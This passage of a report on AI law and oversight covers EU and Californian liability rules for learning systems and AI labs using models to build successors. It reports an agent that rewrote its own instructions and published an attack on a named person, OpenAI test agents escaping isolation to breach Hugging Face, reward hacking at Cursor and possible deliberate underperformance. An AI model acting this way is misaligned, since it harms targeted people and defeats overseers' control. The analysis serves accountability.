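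OpenClaw's makers had no such switch. Their software runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and they could neither see Rathbun nor stop it. They did choose the defaults, though, and it was a poor default to invite an agent to rewrite its own instructions with no independent record. A determined operator would remove any safeguard, since anyone can alter free software, but this operator appears to have been more careless than determined, and careless people tend to keep the defaults.

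A change log would not have stopped Rathbun from fixing any bugs. It therefore avoids the harder objection from critics of OpenClaw, who say that the software is useful only because it is dangerous and that making it safe would turn it back into a chatbot. That objection may hold for the software's access to files and accounts.

The operator kept switching between model providers, so each provider saw only part of what the agent did and could hardly have noticed its instructions drifting over several days. But the attack was a single text about a named person, and one model presumably wrote most of it. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a post when someone asks on their websites. If a commercial model wrote this one, its provider had a chance to prevent it and should find out why the model did not refuse. If the operator was running an open model on their own machine,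 no provider could have seen anything. The operator has not said which model it was, so no particular company can be asked to explain.

### Duties that would have made a difference

The precautions that would have worked depend partly on what happened. Limiting what the agent could edit would have helped only if the agent wrote the combative lines itself, but the limit is still sensible and easy to apply. The agent could add to its notes freely, while a person would have to approve any change to its goals, permissions or rules for dealing with people.

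Requiring a person to read anything the agent wrote about a named individual before it went online would probably have prevented the attack, regardless of who wrote SOUL.md. This review would have taken the operator a few minutes. It would not have stopped an operator who wanted the attack, and only identifying operators addresses that possibility.

Shambaugh wants agents to be traceable to their operators, operators to be liable for them, and platforms to enforce both. He contrasts Rathbun with the news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using quotations that AI had made up and attributed to him. Ars Technica admitted the error and its reporter apologised, because readers knew whom to complain to. Shambaugh could only ask on his blog for people running OpenClaw agents to check whether Rathbun was theirs.

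Publicly naming the operator of an agent that offends thousands of people may expose the operator to mass harassment. GitHub could instead keep the name confidential, pass on complaints, and suspend the agent's account if nobody answered within a day. Shambaugh would then have had a way to reach the operator on the first evening.

Anyone who stops an agent should keep the data on the machine. Rathbun's operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026). This ended the agent, but it also destroyed any earlier versions of SOUL.md, saved memories and messages that might have shown who wrote "Don't stand down" and whether anyone had ordered the attack.

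## European and Californian law on systems that keep learning

MJ Rathbun's operator destroyed records that might have shown who changed the agent's instructions. People harmed by a learning system may face the same lack of evidence, and they also need a law that establishes whom they can sue. The European Union has two laws that deal with learning after sale. The AI Act sets duties for companies that build, sell or use AI systems, and the revised Product Liability Directive sets out who is liable when a defective product injures somebody. California has a much shorter law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm by itself.

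### What the AI Act requires of systems that learn

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts most of its duties on the providers of high-risk systems. A provider is roughly the developer that markets a system under its own name. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or scores loan applicants, and AI used as a safety component in certain products.

*Article 3 Definitions* (2024), part of the European Union's AI Act, describes an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that fixed systems also count, so a company cannot avoid the Act by freezing its model. Learning in use does not by itself make a system high-risk.

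Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it performs unexpectedly, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. These requirements concern the decision loop, so a recruiter who can override every ranking may still have no say in what the software learns from those choices, like Cursor's users.

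If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires its provider to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. Suppose software ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' choices of whom to interview. If it ranks women too low, recruiters will interview few of them, and the software will treat the missing interviews as evidence that its rankings were right. The provider could counter this by having recruiters judge a random share of applications without seeing the ranking. But the rule concerns biased outputs, so it may not cover a system that learns to avoid difficult work, as Cursor's Composer did.

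Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. When a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

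This is close to the FDA's change control plans for medical devices and has the same weakness. A provider could describe the planned changes so loosely that almost anything the system learned would fit. The FDA at least reviews each plan before the product goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment. Monitoring after sale therefore has to catch much of what the first assessment misses. One reason the European Union gives for requiring it is that some systems continue to "learn".

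### Most of these duties do not apply yet

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Part of the AI Act | Subject | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 | Definitions of an AI system and a substantial modification | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 14, 15 and 25 | Human oversight, feedback loops, and modifiers who become providers | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices |
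| Article 43(4) | New assessment after a substantial modification | Since 2 August 2026 on paper, but it has little effect until the requirements it checks apply |

Companies must already take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, though the July amendments made this duty weaker.

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the postponed duties begin will generally be exempt from them unless its *design* later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear how the general rule applies to a system that keeps the same learning algorithm but learns to behave very differently. The provider can say that the design has not changed, which is probably right on a literal reading. On that reading, a company could put a learning system on the market shortly before the deadline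 and let it keep changing for years without meeting the new requirements.

The amendments also narrow the meaning of "safety component". AI that improves performance or convenience without affecting safety does not qualify, so Matthias's lift software, which shortened waiting times, would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. AI whose failure would endanger people's health or safety does qualify, so software that decides how long a lift's doors stay open probably would. Its manufacturer might argue that it doesn't qualify because a separate sensor stops the doors from hurting anyone, but whether that was right would depend on how reliable the sensor was.

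### When a user takes on the provider's duties

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer does the last of these if it uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It still has to give the new provider technical documentation, warn of known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. But it does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general-purpose system could presumably do that in one sentence of its terms of use, and the employer would then have to assess a model it knew little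 about.

Article 25 is written for a person who makes a modification. A hospital that deliberately retrains its diagnostic software outside the provider's plan clearly makes one. It is less clear who makes the modification when the software learns from the hospital's patients during ordinary use and changes in ways the plan doesn't cover. In that case it seems fairer to leave the duties with the original provider, since otherwise a hospital could become a provider without deciding to change anything.

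### A lift door that learns to close too soon

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It explicitly treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. It applies to products that companies market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

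Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law, which is the law an injured person sues under. If a state is late, people generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. When the directive starts to help someone may therefore depend on where the accident happens.

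Suppose a learning lift enters service in an office building in September 2027, in a country that has adopted the rules. At first, its doors stay open for five seconds at each stop. The software learns that shorter stops reduce waiting times, so it shortens them by a tenth of a second each week. After 30 weeks, the doors stay open for two seconds, and they close on a woman with a walking frame. She falls, breaks her hip, pays €14,000 for treatment and loses €6,000 in earnings.

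She must first show that the lift was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court must consider how the lift could reasonably be used, including by people who walk slowly, and what effect its ability to keep learning has had. The directive's introductory notes, called recitals, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The court must also consider when the lift left the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer is still updating the software in 2033, the court may judge the lift by the level of safety people would expect that year.

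She also has to prove that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. She was in the lift for a few seconds, while the manufacturer may have months of data. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the door timings for each week. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the lift was defective. The court must also presume this if the lift did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.

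A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is *likely*, without explaining how the lift's software works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Disclosure helps her less if the manufacturer never recorded the door timings. According to the recitals, a product that lacks legally required logs breaks a safety rule, so the court should presume a defect. But the AI Act's logging requirement will not apply to lifts until August 2028. Until then, unless another law requires logs, a manufacturer that kept no record of its lift's changes may be better off than one that kept a damaging record.

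The manufacturer has several possible replies:

| The manufacturer's argument | How the directive treats it |
|---|---|
| The lift was safe when it entered service | No defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control |
| The manual warned that door times might change | A warning cannot make an otherwise defective lift safe |
| Other passengers' behaviour taught the lift to hurry | Other people's acts do not reduce what the manufacturer owes her |
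| She was careless | May reduce or remove liability if she was at fault |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | A defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed it |

Matthias accepted essentially the same defence for the manufacturer in his example, that the lift was safe at first. That defence fails here because the directive defines control broadly. A manufacturer keeps control of a product if it supplies or authorises software changes, or is merely able to supply updates. The recitals expressly include machine-learning algorithms among the things that can create liability after sale.

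This should give a manufacturer at most a weak incentive to give up its ability to update a lift so that it can blame later defects on events beyond its control. A lift that can learn dangerous door timings was arguably defective from the start, because its manufacturer set no safe minimum. The manufacturer would also be unable to fix the lift after the first accident. And it has little reason to fear that a fix would count against it in court, since a court may not find the old version defective merely because a better one exists.

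The last defence in the table would probably fail too. Any engineer could foresee that software rewarded for short stops might close the doors too soon, and it does not matter whether the manufacturer thought of it. But the defence could still succeed in the rare cases where Matthias's argument survives, when a machine learns something harmful that nobody had reason to expect, and the victim may then get nothing under the directive. States may keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence, or pass new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them.

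The building's owner is not liable as a manufacturer, though national law may make the owner pay for ignoring complaints about the doors. If another company made the software that controls the doors, the woman can claim the full €20,000 from either that company or the lift's manufacturer, and the two companies can settle between themselves how to split it.

### Why the missed meeting is different

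Matthias's executive, stuck on the 34th floor, lost money but was not injured. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the executive could not claim for the missed meeting even if the lift was plainly defective. The executive's company could not claim either, because the directive compensates only individuals.

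Now suppose the doors break the executive's wrist on the way to the same meeting, and the executive loses a bonus as a result. The lost bonus might be recoverable, because the directive covers financial losses that result from an injury, though national law decides how to calculate them. An uninjured executive who lost the same bonus because of the same defect would have no claim. The company's lost contract would still be excluded.

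It is reasonable to limit the directive in this way. One stuck lift can make dozens of people late, and a manufacturer could hardly predict each person's losses. The building's owner can ask for a contract that sets compensation for long waits, whereas a passenger with a walking frame cannot negotiate over the doors. Other national laws may also allow a claim for financial loss, especially where there is a contract. But many harms from learning software are not physical. The directive gives no claim to a loan applicant wrongly rejected by a drifting credit model. It also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy unless they lead to damage it covers.

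### California's rule against blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (State of California, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) describes the law as a simple guardrail that will keep working as the technology changes.

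The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It creates no new duty to pay, so the injured person still needs a claim under some other law. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was at fault.

The rule mainly stops defendants from treating the machine as an independent wrongdoer. If a burglar uses a ladder that a builder left outside, the builder can argue that the burglar's free choice caused the theft. A company whose agent damages someone's computer can no longer argue the same about the agent. A lift manufacturer in California could not defend itself by saying that the lift had changed its own program, but it could still argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected the change. The more serious part of Matthias's argument rests on that point. The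 two defences will sometimes be hard to tell apart, because a defendant can describe the same facts as "the agent decided to do it" or as "nobody could have seen this coming".

AB 316 covers some cases that the European directive leaves out. It is not limited to companies or to physical harm, so it would apply to Rathbun's operator if Scott Shambaugh sued over the false claims in the agent's blog post. The operator could not argue in defense that the agent acted alone, but could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

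### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The state's central complaint is about how OpenAI tested its own experimental models, not about agents rewriting themselves.

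Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring alert on 27 June warned OpenAI of suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, after removing protections built into its public products. It says that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during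 testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, has published technical and independent reports, has strengthened its safeguards, and will keep working with the attorney general. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes a fuller statement in which the company adds that it notified the affected organisations.

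The argument that every lab has the same problem could help or hurt OpenAI. If its precautions were as good as its competitors', they are harder to call unreasonable. But OpenAI should have expected a danger that every major lab has identified. The June alert strengthens the state's case on this point if it gave staff a real chance to recognise how serious the problem was. The state has yet to prove its allegations.

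California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not under AB 316, which restricts defences but creates no right to sue. AB 316 might come up if OpenAI blamed the agents' autonomy, but a court would have to decide whether it covers a suit by the state, since it refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff" and the break-in was at Hugging Face.

The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, court-ordered changes to its testing would probably matter more than a fine of around $400,000.

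Hugging Face would not be entitled to compensation under the EU's product liability directive, because it is a company, OpenAI had not put the experimental models on the market, and the directive does not count a data breach in itself as damage. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. A court might have to decide whether that exception covers a test that the company meant to be isolated but that the agents got out of.

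### Many small changes and several modifiers

The timing of the lift's doors changed by a tenth of a second a week, so no single week's change looks substantial. Where product safety law sets no threshold, the directive counts a modification as substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. Comparing the doors' current timing with the original five seconds should eventually reveal the drift, as it did with the medical software.

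But the European Union also treats a product substantially changed by continuous learning as newly put into service when the modification is "actually made". Gradual learning may have no such moment. The date matters because a person generally has ten years from when a product enters service to bring a claim, and a substantial modification restarts that period. If the doors of a lift installed in 2027 hurt someone in 2038, the claim would be too late unless a court found that the lift had become a new product after 2028. A similar argument could bring lifts installed before December 2026 under the new rules.

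The law is also unsettled on what happens when several parties change a system in turn. Suppose a maintenance firm replaces the lift's door software without the manufacturer's consent, and two years later a second firm retrains that software for a hospital. If both modifications are substantial, each firm counts as a manufacturer of what it modified. A firm can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its modification did not affect. A firm that replaced a motor can do this fairly easily, but the second firm may be unable to identify any unaffected part of the software, because retraining may have altered nearly every weight in the model.

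The injured passenger can claim in full from any firm that is liable. This is fair to her but could be quite unfair to the second firm if the fault came from the first firm's data and the first firm has closed. The AI Act's amended Article 25 offers limited help. It requires the "initial provider" to share documents with new providers, but a court would have to decide whether that term means only the original manufacturer or also includes the first firm, which probably knows more about the software that caused the injury. The second firm would do well to test and keep a copy of what it received.

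### Free software and private users

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If the lift's manufacturer builds such software into its product, the manufacturer, rather than the volunteers who wrote the software, is liable for any defect in it. This is sensible because the volunteers earn nothing from the lift and may not know it exists, while the manufacturer can test their code before using it.

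The directive may leave nobody liable when nobody sells the finished product. A private person can combine a free agent program with a free model and run them at home. If the agent deletes a neighbour's family photographs, the neighbour has lost the kind of data that the directive protects. But the software's makers may be exempt, and so may the person running it, who never marketed it or used it commercially. The neighbour would then have to rely on other national law, and would usually need to show that the person had been careless.

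Suppliers can also lose the exemption when they charge no money, because software still counts as commercial if the supplier takes personal data in exchange and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. Whether an agent program offered for free is exempt could therefore depend on what its makers do with users' data.

The AI Act has a related gap. A provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers that gives it the information and access it needs to comply, but the Act exempts suppliers that publish free and open-source tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models. The provider can inspect the code of such a tool but cannot require its developers to explain why they changed it.

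### Robots that outgrow their tests

A safety standard that requires only one test, before sale, relies on the robot continuing to behave as it did in that test. For now most robots probably will, because developers train most humanoid robots in advance and freeze them before use, according to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026). But researchers are working on robots that update their own movements, perception, memory and plans, as well as their software's model of the robot's body as its parts wear out.

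Such a robot's learning loop would run over hours or months, and a safe robot would make only updates that keep it within set limits. Nguyen and colleagues find that existing systems do not explicitly ensure that an update preserves every safety-critical ability, so a robot that learns to carry boxes faster could become worse at stopping for a child. Existing safeguards also largely overlook changes to the model of the robot's body. The job of checking updates is also shifting from people to world models, AI models that predict the effects of the robot's actions.

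Nguyen and colleagues propose evaluating such robots over time, including by measuring how often updates make them less safe, but they know of no benchmark designed for this. A regulator could adopt part of the idea now by requiring manufacturers to repeat the original safety tests after each significant update.

European law has not settled what it will require of robots that keep learning. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery, which includes most robots, out of the part of the AI Act where Articles 14, 15 and 25 apply directly. The European Commission must instead add AI safety requirements to the regulation on machinery, and those must apply by 2 August 2028. The Product Liability Directive will apply before then. If a robot sold in 2027 learns to move in a way that breaks someone's arm, its manufacturer may have to pay compensation, even though the Commission has not yet specified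 how manufacturers should test what their robots learn.

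## AI laboratories whose models help build the next models

At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI systems do much of the work of building other AI systems. Most of this work happens before there is a product to test, whereas a regulator can obtain a robot and repeat its safety tests. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that each version of its model Claude could soon build the next one without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Neither company has reached that point.

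Claude helps to write the software and run the experiments behind Anthropic's next model, and that model then helps with the one after it. Claude does not rewrite its own weights during this work. Both companies therefore have successor-building systems, in which people still do some of the work.

### Who does which job

*When AI builds itself* compares the jobs Anthropic gives Claude with the stages of an engineer's career. A beginner gets a defined task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and chooses the method. The most senior engineers decide what the team should build next. Claude now does the first two kinds of work, and people mostly do the third.

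OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division. By then OpenAI had met its target of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

| Job | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
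| Choose problems | Suggests next steps and experiments | Set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue |
| Write code | Writes most of it at Anthropic | Give the goal, direct and review |
| Run experiments | Runs them and watches training | Choose which are worth running, and step in when agents go wrong |
| Review results | Checks proposed code changes for faults | Read some of the code and judge which results to trust |
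| Train, pause or release a model | Supplies test results and analysis | Decide |

People in these companies still set the goal, choose most of the feedback, approve the new model and can stop the work. They are least able to see what changed. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Agents are also replacing some of the conversations in which researchers learned what their colleagues were doing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. That saves time, but the team loses a regular way of hearing about faults.

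### What the companies' figures count

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines in production software that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

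A model can write most of a laboratory's code without doing most of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks that estimate was somewhat high too.

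In a survey by METR (2026), a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI models, estimates of AI's benefit depended heavily on whether the question was about speed or value. Respondents said that AI had made them three times as fast, by the median estimate, but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who builds ten tools in the time one used to take may build some that nobody needs. METR gives reasons to doubt even the smaller figure.

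OpenAI measures how often its agents finish a research task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results of OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

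The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so 46% does not mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. If researchers start handing over harder tasks, the rate could fall even as the agents improve. In the September report, an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. Using AI judges makes it possible to score thousands of sessions, but it also means that AI now provides part of the feedback on its own work.

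People still have to steer the longer tasks. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent's hour may achieve much more or much less than a person's, so the ratio measures activity rather than research output. Spending is perhaps a better sign of how much the company values the agents' help. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day in August, at customer prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users by November.

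### METR's estimate that progress has doubled

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of how fast the models themselves improve, which none of the figures above measures. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

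METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

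When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the acceleration at Anthropic look larger than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests, which would not mean that Anthropic's acceleration was overstated.

METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic now makes two years of progress at the old pace in one year, and AI accounts for roughly 0.8 of the extra year. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence concerns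 tasks with clear answers, and METR could not see everything inside Anthropic.

An eightfold rise in code is quite compatible with a doubling of progress. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, which says that the slow parts of a process limit its overall speed. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

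Suppose coding once took half of the total time and is now eight times as fast. The whole process is then about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.0625)). Even if coding took no time, the whole process would be only twice as fast. The next gain would have to come from speeding up the other half, which includes choosing experiments and checking results. A company that wants to go faster therefore has a strong reason to delegate the jobs that people still do.

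### Do people still set the direction?

Anthropic says that its people still choose the goals while Claude increasingly works out how to reach them. In an April 2026 experiment that fits this description, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

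The score had a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. A method's score was the share of the gap that it recovered:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, which would be a score of 64.6 on this invented scale. The agents recovered 97%, which would be a score of 79.4.

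The agents had more time. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, whereas two people working forty-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours between them. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Still, two people could not have gained the missing 74 points just by working longer days, and the agents' research cost $22.50 an hour, a rate most employers would accept.

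People made two important decisions, choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules, so Anthropic's claim holds for this experiment. A clear score let the agents test one idea after another, but much of research has no such score. A bad score would have misled them just as efficiently, much as a flaw in Cursor's reward taught its Composer model to put off difficult edits. But people made their decisions at the start and the agents did everything between the question and the answer, which shows that people can have real power over the direction of research while doing very little of the work.

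#### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing the next step in a research session. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

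Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. This is a low standard, because Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

If a share *p* of all moments were detours, a model that beat the researcher at 64% of detours and 20% of other moments would beat the researcher in 64*p* + 20(1 − *p*) per cent of cases overall. Mythos Preview would therefore have been the better guide overall only if the researcher took a wrong turn at more than about 68% of moments. It could still have been very useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

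The comparison has other limits. The judge was a Claude model, and knowing how a session ended makes the right step look more obvious than it was. The test covered only steps within an investigation that a person had already chosen. The results are from the spring, and newer models may do better.

#### How much the choice of problem matters

It seems that an AI that cannot choose research problems can still make a laboratory much faster, even if people keep every large decision. Anthropic argues that important new ideas in AI come years apart, and that progress in between comes mostly from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude is good at. This is its reply to the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research, so an AI that cannot do it will never drive progress by itself.

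People can lose some control over AI research even when they still make the final decisions. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue. When AI agents generate many of the options and summarise the results, people choose from a list they did not write. A manager can still refuse a project or change the goal, but finds it harder to notice options that nobody proposed.

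OpenAI's data do not show who sets the direction of the work either. The company sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a tiny share, but planning takes few words. An instruction such as "Drop this line of work and double the other one" could redirect a department for months and might lead to a million lines of code. Finding out who sets the direction would require sampling important decisions and tracing where each idea came from, who argued for it and whether anyone seriously considered an alternative.

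### When output grows eightfold and reading does not

Human control is under the most strain during review. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and an invented example shows why.

Suppose an engineer in 2024 writes 500 lines of code a day, and a colleague can carefully read that many and no more. By 2026 the engineer directs Claude and produces 4,000 lines a day. The colleague still reads 500, so the share of the code that a person reads falls to one eighth. Lines of code are a fair measure of how much a reviewer has to read, though they may be a poor measure of productivity.

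Suppose every 1,000 lines contain one serious fault. Over ten working days, the engineer used to produce five faults, and the colleague had a chance to catch each of them. Now there are 40, and the colleague sees about five of them.

The company can let AI read the rest. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change before it goes in. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If it caught a third of the 35 unread faults in the example, about 23 would remain. It could catch a much larger share of ordinary faults, since the bugs in Anthropic's test had already got past good engineers. But a reviewer built on the same model as the author may overlook the same things the author did.

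The colleague can also read the most dangerous eighth of the code instead of a random eighth. If the code that controls training, security and permissions makes up an eighth of the total and contains 30 of the 40 faults, then reading 500 lines a day is enough to see three quarters of the faults. This is probably the best use of limited attention. But somebody has to decide which code is dangerous, and if an AI decides, it determines which code people read.

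People can check some work by its results, without reading it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. The drop in the error count shows that the fixes worked, but it would not show whether one of them had introduced a new weakness.

The hardest case would be a model that did poor work on purpose and did not say so. A person who reads one result in eight would have trouble telling deliberate poor work from ordinary failure.

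When something goes wrong, the colleague who approved the change is easy to blame. But an engineer who approves 4,000 lines a day after reading 500 is in much the same position as Rafaela Vasquez after Uber removed the second operator. The managers who decide how fast code can be added have more control. They can slow it to the speed at which people read, hire more reviewers, or accept that most of it will go unread. They also know how much of the code is being read, so they can hardly claim afterwards that they were unaware of the risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular fault.

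### Thresholds and what METR made of them

Both companies have promised to take extra precautions when their models reach certain levels of ability. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research, and it publishes risk reports in which it assesses its models against that threshold. METR has reviewed that part of the reports twice.

The first review, by METR (2026) in May, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. It also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

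The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November and covered the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

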